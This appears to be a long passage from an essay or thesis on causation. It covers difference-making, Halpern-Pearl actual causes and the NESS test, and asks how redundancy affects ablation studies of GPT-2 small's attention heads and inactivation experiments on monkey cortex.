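List and Menzies develop this idea into a rival to both Kim's view and the program account. They define difference-making by two conditions. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

1. G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present.
2. G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

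They take the motivation from Stephen Yablo, who argued that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Yablo's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things and pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough for the pecking, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one. The target's redness is therefore proportional to the pecking, while its being crimson includes more detail than needed.

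Yablo's criterion used a form of screening off. One property screens off another from an effect if something with the first property but not the second would still have caused the effect. A proportional cause screens off all its more specific versions, and none of its more general versions screens it off. Red screens off crimson, since the pigeon would have pecked at a red target that was not crimson. Being coloured doesn't screen off red, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue target. List and Menzies do not adopt this criterion because it assumes that mental properties are related to neural ones as red is to crimson, which not all non-reductive physicalists accept. Their two conditions yield the same result for the pigeon without that assumption.

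When a cause can take many values, the conditions also identify a threshold. In List and Menzies' example, patients recover if they take 150 mg or more of a drug and not otherwise, and one patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. The second condition likewise removes the left-hand seats from the explanation of the conductor's annoyance, provided coughs from the right count as relevantly similar.

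In David Lewis's standard logic for counterfactuals, the first condition, "if F were present, G would be present", is automatically true when F and G are both in fact present. Anything that accompanied the effect would therefore meet it. To avoid this, List and Menzies treat some situations that did not occur as being just as close to the actual one as it is to itself, and require the condition to hold in all of them.

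One of Lewis's examples suggests why this matters. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. Another candidate, who would otherwise have had it, moves to a distant city, marries someone there and has descendants. Without the letter, a particular descendant would never have been born and so would never have died. The death therefore depends on the letter, yet few people would say that the letter caused it. Woodward's explanation, which List and Menzies take up, is that the connection from the letter to the death is extremely fragile, since the letter could easily have been written without leading to that marriage or that descendant.

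Whether a property makes a difference can depend on what counts as relevantly similar. If the alternative to the crimson target was a blue one, the pigeon would not have pecked at it, so being crimson makes a difference. List and Menzies assume that the nearest alternative is another shade of red. They leave the choice partly to context, as Woodward does, and say that different sciences may have different rules for it. In an ablation experiment, the experimenter makes much of this choice by picking the replacement value, which determines the alternative to compare with the normal run.

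### When one level excludes another

The pigeon is a counterexample to Kim's exclusion principle if causes are difference-makers. Being crimson is sufficient for the pecking, and redness supervenes on being crimson, so the principle implies that redness is not a cause, whereas the two conditions for difference-making imply that it is.

List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to a study of monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a region that encodes plans to reach for targets. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The recorded signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of individual firings have the same average. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and one exact pattern of firing realizes that intention. Had that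 pattern not occurred, another would probably have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit, so it was the intention that made the difference rather than the exact pattern.

Kim would not accept this as a refutation, because the exclusion principle was about causes that produce their effects. List and Menzies reply that nobody has said clearly what production is. Woodward suggests reading it as robust sufficiency, where the effect would follow the cause across many changes in the background. List and Menzies answer with an example from the literature on explanation, in which a man takes a contraceptive pill and does not become pregnant. The outcome robustly follows his taking the pill, but the pill has nothing to do with it, since he could not have become pregnant anyway. The example defeats that reading of production, but it does not show that there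 is no such thing as production, which Jackson and Pettit had in mind when they said that bits of a square peg press against the board.

Under List and Menzies' revised exclusion principle, a property and its realizer cannot both be causes of the same effect, even when causation is understood as difference-making rather than sufficiency. Weslake sets out the original and revised principles together in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*. The original starts from a lower-level property that is merely sufficient for the effect, whereas the revised one applies the same notion of cause at both levels.

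The two conditions explain why the revised principle holds in many cases. Suppose an intention makes a difference to an action, and a neural state N realizes the intention. N meets the first condition, because every relevantly similar situation with N also has the intention, and the action occurs in all of those. The second condition requires the action to be absent from the relevantly similar situations without N. It is absent from those that also lack the intention. But if another state realizes the intention in some of them, the action still occurs there, because the intention meets the first condition. N then fails the second condition. The intention therefore excludes N as a cause whenever it could easily have had another realizer that led to the same action.

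List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, and they call the relation between such an intention and the action realization-insensitive. Exclusion can also go upwards. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, being crimson would make the difference and being red would not, because the pigeon would ignore a scarlet target.

The revised principle does not hold in general, because both levels can make a difference if the connection is realization-sensitive. This happens if losing N would mean losing the intention, or if the nearest situations with another realizer are relatively remote and the action does not occur in them. Whether a higher-level cause excludes its realizer is therefore an empirical question about the particular system. List and Menzies think that higher-level sciences usually look for realization-insensitive relations, so they expect downwards exclusion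 to be common. In those cases the intention would be a cause and the neural state would not, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion.

### Programming without making a difference

It would be strange to conclude that the neural state had no causal part in the action. Pettit (2017), in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, avoids this conclusion by relating difference-making to programming. A property makes a difference to an effect only if it programs for the effect and the property's absence programs for the effect's absence. Every difference-maker therefore programs for its effect, but a property can program for an effect without making a difference to it.

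Suppose that a neural state N1 realizes an intention and leads to an action, and that if N1 had not occurred, another state, N2, would have realized the same intention and led to the same action. N1 can itself be realized by different arrangements of molecules in the neurons. The action would have followed whichever arrangement realized N1, so N1 programs for the action. But N1's absence does not program for the action's absence, because N2 could occur instead and the action would still follow. N1 is therefore not a difference-maker. The intention is a difference-maker, provided that the action would not have occurred without it. Since the intention and N1 both program for the action, both can be causally relevant to it.

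A removal test shows only what happens when a state is absent. If someone removes N1 and the action still occurs, N1 did not make the difference between acting and not acting. But N1 may still have been programming for the action. The result also does not show that N1 was inefficacious, since N1 was the state that produced the movement at the neural level.

The outcome also depends on how the experimenter removes the state. A lesion that destroyed the tissue needed for both N1 and N2 would stop the action, so N1 might look like a difference-maker. If the intervention prevented only N1, N2 could still produce the action.

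### Why redundant causes make the comparison harder

Pettit sets overdetermination aside in comparing programming with difference-making, as do List and Menzies. List and Menzies have a principled reason for thinking that their own examples differ from cases of overdetermination. An intention and its realizer are not independent, since nobody can remove the intention and leave its realizer in place. It is therefore not useful to ask what the realizer would have done without the intention. Two members of a firing squad are independent, so it makes sense to ask what would have happened if only one had fired.

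If each of two shots was enough to kill the victim, neither made a difference, because the victim would have died without it. Only the fact that at least one shot was fired meets both conditions. Without the restriction, the definition would imply that neither shot was a cause of the death. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the same difficulty for Lewis's 1973 theory, and note that later counterfactual accounts handle it by asking whether the effect would depend on one cause if the other were absent.

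Attention heads are more like the members of the firing squad than like an intention and its realizer, because an experimenter can remove GPT-2 small's name mover heads and leave their substitutes in place, or do the reverse. Several heads can also make "Mary" more likely on the same run, whereas N2 would have occurred only if N1 had not. The case of N1 and N2 therefore shows that a removal test can miss a state that programs for an effect, but that case alone is not enough to determine how to divide responsibility among heads that were all active.

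Pettit also requires that nothing else independently makes the effect inevitable. Without this restriction, a man's taking the contraceptive pill would count as programming for his not becoming pregnant, because that result follows however taking the pill is realized, whatever the brand or dose.

This restriction matters for redundant systems because a removal test cannot distinguish N1 from the pill. Removing either one leaves the effect in place, even though N1 brought the action about and the pill did nothing. Similarly, GPT-2 small may keep predicting "Mary" whether someone removes a name mover or a head unrelated to names. A null result is therefore compatible with the claim that the removed head programmed for the answer, but it is not evidence for that claim.

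Telling these cases apart requires a situation in which nothing else already guarantees the effect. A drug trial would give the pill to people who could otherwise become pregnant. In the firing squad, one would ask whether one shot would have killed if the other had missed. For a head, denoising comes closest to this, because the other heads are not already supplying the answer on the altered prompt. One can also measure the head's direct effect on the output, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

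## Formal tests for causes that have substitutes

Removing a component to see whether the output changes tests for what David Lewis called causal dependence. When two events have both occurred, the second causally depends on the first if it would not have occurred without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis meant us to imagine the cause absent while everything before it stays the same. Ablation meets this condition automatically, since overwriting an activation changes nothing upstream.

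### Where counterfactual dependence fails

The standard counterexamples to the but-for test involve two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together and either would have been enough to shatter the bottle, the shattering is overdetermined, as in the firing squad case. It depends on neither throw, so the test implies that neither caused it.

In the other version, a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The shattering still does not depend on Suzy's throw, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. But here Suzy clearly broke the bottle and Billy did not.

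Lewis set overdetermination aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about it for a theory to match. He handled preemption by treating a chain of dependences as enough for causation. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first pull the trigger. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would have fired instead. But it does depend on the first assassin's bullet being in mid-air, because by then the second has given up, and the bullet's being there depends on the first assassin's taking aim.

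This does not identify Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock is on its way throughout the flight of hers, so the shattering does not depend on any stage of that flight. In 2000 Lewis proposed instead that a cause influences when and how its effect occurs. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken a little differently, whereas a small change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. But if Billy had thrown early enough to hit first, that larger change would have made a difference, so the theory has to say which changes are small enough to count. The theory also seems to count too many things as causes. Rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February influences when the fire occurs, but few people would say that the rain caused the fire.

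Another approach is to ask whether the effect would depend on the cause if one ignored the backup process. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes this as the natural approach. It is hard, though, to say exactly what ignoring the process involves.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The most influential answer comes from two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They describe a situation by variables and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of others. The preemption case needs five variables, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT), whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH), whether Billy's does (BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS). Three equations connect them:

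- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. The but-for test sets ST to 0 and recomputes the rest. SH becomes 0, so BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows some of the other variables to stay at the values they actually had. Let M be the model, u the background conditions and φ the effect. X is one variable or a set of variables, and x is its actual value. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

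- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the effect both actually occurred.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and some alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values, the effect would not have occurred.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in the model, and the square brackets contain the values imposed from outside. The variables in W are the witnesses. If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, Halpern takes BH as the witness. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, so BH is held at 0. When ST is also set to 0, nothing hits the bottle and it survives. No choice of witness makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether Billy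 throws or not.

The verdict depends on the model having variables for the hits as well as the throws. A coarser model with the single equation "BS = ST or BT" would be the same for preemption and overdetermination, so the definition would give the same verdict in both cases.

Witnesses are also useful in less artificial cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men who apply for loans and rejects everyone else without checking. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not have changed the outcome, since the bank would then have rejected her for her credit score, and neither would changing only her credit, since the bank would not have checked it. But Alice did not actually fail a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed while changing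 her gender, she gets the loan. No fact we could hold fixed would make the rejection depend on her credit in this way, so her gender was the cause.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition was more permissive, letting the other variables take values they did not actually have. One could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown. This alone would make Billy's throw a cause too, since one could equally suppose that Suzy had not thrown. The original definition therefore also required the effect to occur under the same supposition when the candidate cause is present, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw and BH returns to its actual value of 0. The modified definition does not need the extra condition because it keeps every witness at its actual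 value.

Legal theory offers a different kind of test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) attributes to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and its detailed development to Richard Wright. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). It belongs to a set of events that occurred and were together sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without it. The result depends on whether the events that occurred were sufficient, not on what would have replaced the cause. The original test does not define "sufficient". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, defines it using the same kind of equations that Halpern uses. A set of values is sufficient for an effect if the effect's equation yields that effect whatever values the other variables take. The test can then be applied to each link in a causal chain.

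### Two numerical examples

Suppose two units with activations a1 and a2 feed into an output Y = min(1, a1 + a2), which is the sum of the activations capped at 1. In one case, the saturated pair, both units are at 1 on the ordinary run. In the other, the backup pair, the second unit responds to the first so that a2 = 1 − a1. On the ordinary run a1 is 1, so a2 is 0. Removing a unit means setting it to 0.

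| Intervention | Y, saturated pair | Y, backup pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(1, 1 + 1) = 1 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| Remove a1 | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 |
| Remove a2 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| Remove both | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 |
| Remove a1, hold a2 at its original value | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 |

Removing the units one at a time or together gives the same results in both pairs. The results differ only when a2 is held at its original value, which is 1 in the saturated pair and 0 in the backup pair. Joint removal therefore shows that the units can substitute for each other, but not whether both were initially active. In the saturated pair, restoring either unit after removing both brings Y back to 1.

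The definitions give these verdicts on what caused Y to be 1:

| Definition | Saturated pair | Backup pair |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | Neither unit | Neither unit |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Each unit | a1 only |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | The two units together, each being part of the cause | a1 only |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Each unit | a1 only |

For the saturated pair, the original definition allows a2 to be set to 0. Y then depends on a1, so a1 counts as a cause. The modified definition allows a2 to be held only at its actual value of 1, and changing a1 alone then does not lower Y. Changing both units does, so the cause is the pair. On the NESS test, each unit is a cause because its being 1 is sufficient by itself for Y = 1. In the backup pair, Y depends on a1 when a2 is held at its actual value of 0, so a2 = 0 serves as the witness for a1. None of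 the definitions counts a2 as a cause, because its being 0 did not help bring Y to 1.

Lewis's chains can also identify a1 in the backup pair if the model includes the signal that a1 sends to Y. Let that signal be b, so that b = a1 and Y = min(1, b + a2). Removing b alone leaves a1 at 1 and a2 at 0, so Y falls to 0. Y therefore depends on b, and b depends on a1. In a transformer, b would be a head's direct contribution to the output, so measuring direct effects can reveal a head whose removal changes nothing.

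The modified definition's verdict on the saturated pair is disputed. Halpern's version of the example is a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. In Halpern's view, one advantage of the pair verdict is that it distinguishes a fire that either event would have started from one that needed both. Under the original definition, the lightning and the match are each a cause in both cases. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, instead takes the intuitive verdict to be that each of two overdetermining events is a cause by itself. The same paper proves that a definition by Andreas and Guenther, presented as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, is equivalent to a counterfactual one. It is therefore possible to reject the pair verdict, count each event as a cause, and still hold a counterfactual account.

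Halpern also shows that the verdict depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose the model records whether the fire was started by lightning alone, the match alone or both. The match did not start the fire alone. If that fact is held fixed and the lightning is removed, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause in its own right. For someone studying a network, the distinction between "cause" and "part of a cause" may not matter much. A measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Halpern expresses the difference as a number, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the effect depends on the candidate. Each unit in the saturated pair scores 1/2, and a1 in the backup pair scores 1.

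A more serious difficulty is that the equation for the saturated pair also fits cases in which one of the supposed causes did nothing. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote is part of the cause of survival, and under the NESS test it is a cause in its own right, although it had nothing to neutralize. Halpern responds by ranking situations by how normal they are, an approach that goes back to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). In a network, it is easier to check what each component sent to the output on the run in question. Both units in the saturated pair sent 1, whereas a component like the unused antidote would have sent nothing.

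### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller argues that interpretability research misses causes with substitutes, and thinks that redundancy is common in neural networks, though simultaneous, redundant causes may be rare in everyday life. The neurons in a layer all act at once, and some probably have similar effects. Researchers can also prune many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. In Mueller's example, two neurons each raise the activation of a third, but that activation levels off once either is active. Removing either one barely changes the third neuron's activation, so a search that tests one neuron at a time would miss both.

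The two neurons need not have the same function in general. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, and both might help the network to name a country. They would look redundant on a narrow set of questions, so Mueller recommends testing on varied inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also warns that unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not show that a component had no role. It mentions dropout in connection with redundancy. Dropout switches off units at random during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit.

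The problem extends beyond the study of internal components to methods that explain a prediction by finding a changed input with a different outcome. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that these methods apply AC2 without witnesses. They can therefore miss overdetermination and preemption.

Mueller also discusses preemption, using backup heads as the example. If A1 is the component that normally acts and A2 is its backup, Mueller writes that "we would discover A1 through simple counterfactual ablations", but would not find A2 without first ablating A1. The claim about A2 holds for the backup pair, since removing a2 causes no drop while a1 is in place and a drop of 1 once a1 is gone. But the claim about A1 is wrong for this pair, because removing a1 alone causes no drop either.

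The claim does hold for backups that compensate only in part. If a2 were 0.5 × (1 − a1), an ordinary ablation of a1 would reveal its effect by lowering Y from 1 to 0.5. The backups in GPT-2 small also compensate only in part, since removing the three name mover heads still lowered the score slightly. A single ablation therefore measures how far the backup falls short, which can be much less than the component's contribution.

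For both kinds of redundancy, Mueller recommends intervening in two directions, by removing a component where it is active and by injecting a high activation where it is not. This works for the saturated pair, but in the backup pair Y is 1 whatever a1 is, so setting a1 to 1 cannot raise it. This changes if both units need some information x from the input, with a1 = x and a2 = x × (1 − a1). On an altered input where x is 0, both units and Y are 0, and setting a1 to 1 raises Y to 1. Denoising can therefore find a preempting cause if the altered input also disables its backup.

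Injecting a high activation can also mislead, because it shows only what a component could produce. Setting a2 to 1 on the altered input raises Y to 1 as well, although a2 contributed nothing on the ordinary run. Denoising would instead return a2 to its normal value of 0 and leave Y unchanged.

Testing combinations of components would catch more redundant causes, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, note that identifying causes under Halpern's definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Woydt and colleagues can list every actual cause in models of up to 15 variables. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, reach 28, but their variables are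 input features, not components inside the network.

### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder's rolling. But the survival does not depend on the boulder's rolling, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

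A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Lewis's theory makes the boulder a cause of the survival, because it defines causation by chains of dependence, and the survival depends on the ducking, which depends on the boulder. Lewis accepted this result. Boulders generally endanger hikers, but this one did lead to the ducking that saved the hiker's life. The NESS test also makes the boulder a cause when applied link by link. Halpern's modified definition does not, because without the boulder the hiker would survive whether or not the ducking is held fixed.

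Beckers's own definition, the counterfactual NESS definition, keeps the chains but also requires that the cause's absence would not have led to the same effect along the same route or a shortcut through it. The boulder fails this condition because its absence would have led to survival directly, without the duck. In the backup pair, a1 meets the condition because its absence would have led to the effect through a2, which was not on the original route.

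Mueller expects dependence in neural networks to be non-transitive by default, because many neurons influence each neuron and many routes connect any two distant ones. The exception is a bottleneck through which everything must pass, such as the whole residual stream. Experiments that confirm each link in a proposed circuit therefore do not show that its first component affects the output.

Requiring every component to affect the output can exclude features that affect other components in the circuit. Marks and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list, for example with "4" after items 1 to 3. Their circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output. The new circuit led from features that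 detect particular numbers, through features that detect lists of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences. It also included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test data more than counting. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some, but not all, of these local causes.

Mueller argues that one-at-a-time searches would not miss components at random. A network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the searches would then systematically miss the kinds encoded more redundantly. This answers the objection that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search.

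Another possible reply is that overdetermination is a puzzle about yes-or-no events, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Lewis similarly based his later theory on how an event happens rather than whether it happens. Mueller agrees that degrees make partial causes easier to handle, but points out that a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which makes the result yes-or-no again.

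Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, there were examples of preemption in large language models but no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination. When several components push an output in the same direction, their effects generally add up, and each has a measurable effect of its own. In the saturated pair, removing either unit alone has no effect only because Y cannot exceed 1. If Y were a1 + a2, it would start at 2, and removing either unit would lower it to 1.

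The choice of score can impose such a ceiling. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and nothing else favours either name. Counting only these two names, "Mary" has a probability of 99.995%. Removing one head lowers it to 99.3%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. Each head therefore looks almost redundant when the score is probability, even though it contributes half of the logit difference. If the score records only whether "Mary" is more probable than "John", the two heads fully overdetermine the outcome.

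### Six ways to get a null result

Removing a component may also leave the output unchanged because the component has two effects that cancel out. In another of Halpern's examples, the assassin wants to make the bodyguard look good and poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee, so the drinker would have survived either way. But if the poison is held fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause under the modified definition. Halpern thinks this is counterintuitive, since the bodyguard only neutralized a danger that the antidote had created, and again appeals to normality. The result is still informative for a network. If a head adds 1 to the score and also causes a later head to subtract 1, holding the later head fixed reveals both effects.

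The replacement value may also be too close to the original to change the effect. Suppose two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of a pollutant into a river, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. The fish would still have died if the first company had dumped 90 kg, but not if it had dumped nothing. AC2 requires only that some alternative value would have prevented the effect, so the first company's 100 kg was a cause. A test with one replacement value can therefore show that a component mattered, but cannot rule it out as a cause.

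Besides these cases, the table covers the two kinds of component that did nothing on the run, idle backups and irrelevant components.

| Source of the null result | Did the component produce the output? | Which test would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Yes, along with others that were each enough | Remove the others too, then restore this component alone |
| Preemption | Yes | Remove it while holding its substitute at its original value, or measure its direct effect |
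| Idle backup | No, though it would have if the main component had been missing | Check that its direct effect is near zero on the ordinary run, then remove it after removing the main component |
| Effects that cancel | It helped by one route and hindered by another | Remove it while holding fixed the components on one of the routes |
| Replacement value too close to the original | Possibly | Try several replacement values, including some from very different inputs |
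| Plain irrelevance | No | No single test; the output should stay the same under all of the tests above |

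## Inactivation experiments in brains and what makes a part belong to a mechanism

Neuroscientists removed parts of working systems long before anyone ablated an attention head, and they also get null results. They have fewer ways to follow up on these results, because nobody has the brain's equations and no experimenter can replay a trial with one area held at its original activity. Philosophers of neuroscience usually frame the problem in terms of mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities are responsible for some phenomenon, such as a worm backing away when something touches its head. Many parts of the worm have nothing to do with this behavior. Those that belong to the mechanism are called constitutively relevant to the phenomenon.

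### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for constitutive relevance. A part is relevant if changing what it does changes what the whole does, and vice versa. Craver called this mutual manipulability. For example, a touch-sensitive neuron meets both conditions if disabling it stops a worm from backing away, and tapping the worm's head to make it back away also makes the neuron fire.

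The test is meant to exclude side effects and background conditions. Blood flow in the brain rises when someone performs a mental task, but Craver argued that the rise is not part of the mechanism, because preventing it would not stop the person from performing the task. A person needs a beating heart to complete a word from its first letters, but having them complete words is not a way of changing their heartbeat.

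Redundant parts can fail the mutual manipulability test even while they contribute to the mechanism. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give the example of the kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, but normally both contribute. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration stays the same. The removed kidney was part of the mechanism, so mutual manipulability cannot be necessary for constitutive relevance.

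Craver and colleagues say that the success of both manipulations was only meant to be sufficient for a part to be relevant. On Craver's rule, a part is irrelevant if both manipulations fail, and its status is undecided if only one fails. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver did not keep to this rule. He excluded blood flow from the mechanism even though only one manipulation fails, since performing a task does change blood flow. They seem to be right, and this matters for redundancy because the kidney gives the same pattern of results. The body's need to regulate its plasma changes what the kidney does, but removing the kidney changes nothing, so the reasoning that excludes blood flow would also exclude the kidney.

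### Causal betweenness and minimal sufficient sets

Critics also argued that mutual manipulability was incoherent. A whole cannot change unless some of its parts do, so nobody can intervene on the whole alone and then see what happens to a part. Craver and colleagues answer by treating the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, such as the tap and the worm's movement. Three experimental results are then jointly sufficient to show that a part belongs to the mechanism:

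1. When the input is present, inhibiting the part alters or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating the part produces the output.
3. When the input leads to the output, the part is active.

The part's activity must also be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all three. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, which no amount of brushing would do, so researchers would learn little from it about how the worm responds to touch. Ablation can mislead in a similar way, by giving a network values it never normally encounters.

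On this account, a part is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that this reduces constitution to causal mediation. The reduction will disappoint anyone who wanted constitution to be a separate relation, but it makes removal experiments easier to interpret. A kidney, for example, can lie on a causal path from input to output without being needed.

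The three results are still not necessary, because inhibiting one kidney does not change the output. Baumgartner and Casini think a standard test can handle this case. The experimenter blocks the route through the other kidney and checks whether the input still affects the output. This test resembles holding a witness fixed in Halpern's definition, and it likewise requires the experimenter to know the other routes.

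Another approach defines components in a way that allows for redundancy. Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), and Jens Harbecke draw on J. L. Mackie's idea of an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. One kidney, together with its blood supply and whatever else it needs, is sufficient to regulate the plasma. That set would not be sufficient without the kidney, so the kidney belongs to the mechanism even though another set, containing the other kidney instead, is also sufficient. The rise in blood flow does not qualify if every set sufficient for the mental task remains sufficient without it.

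Craver and colleagues find this account promising for redundant mechanisms, but say that it still has to be fitted to particular occasions. For example, a hospital's standby generator belongs to a minimal set that is sufficient for keeping the lights on, but it does nothing on an ordinary day. Excluding it on that day requires counting only conditions that actually held, which brings the account close to the NESS test. It then requires finding out whether the part was running, which is hard to do in a brain.

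### Silencing two areas in monkeys that judge motion

Much of the research on how brains make simple decisions concerns two areas of the monkey cortex. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion in particular directions. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) are active when the monkey plans an eye movement. While a monkey judges which way something is moving, the firing of LIP neurons gradually rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger, as one would expect if the neurons were adding up the evidence.

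Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether decisions depend on area MT or area LIP. Two monkeys watched a patterned display for just over a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the net direction of motion. The researchers first recorded from both areas and calculated each neuron's choice probability. This is the probability that, if a monkey saw the same motion twice and chose differently, one could tell from the neuron's firing rate which choice went with which trial. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, where 0.5 is chance, so LIP activity was much more closely related to the decision.

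They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, at the sites where they had found the most neurons typical of each area. They confirmed the silencing with nearby electrodes and estimated that it extended at least 2.5 mm from the injection.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

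The monkeys' performance recovered when the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field that the silenced region of MT did not cover, so the drug had not simply made them inattentive. In LIP, the test statistic implies that the change in sensitivity plausibly lay between roughly a 9% fall and a 2% rise, which rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the one in MT. Silencing LIP also did not bias the monkeys towards either target.

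The LIP injections did affect performance on another task. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. The null result was therefore not due to a failed injection.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether the brain was compensating for the silenced LIP. Neither accuracy nor bias changed systematically during the sessions, including 13 in which they tested the monkeys during the drug infusion. In six more experiments, they placed both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, so that the other hemisphere could not easily take over, and again found no clear deficit. They concluded that LIP did not appear to be critical for these decisions, but acknowledged that other areas working in parallel might have made it unnecessary.

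Results from rodents are also mixed. Katz and colleagues cite a similar null result for the parietal cortex of rats from *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (Erlich, Brunton and colleagues, 2015). In mice, however, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing any of several areas, including the parietal cortex, impairs the accumulation of evidence.

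### A bias that wears off

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had silenced too little of LIP and that other neurons had made up for the loss. They mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth received a different drug that suppressed neurons the researchers had made sensitive to it. Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

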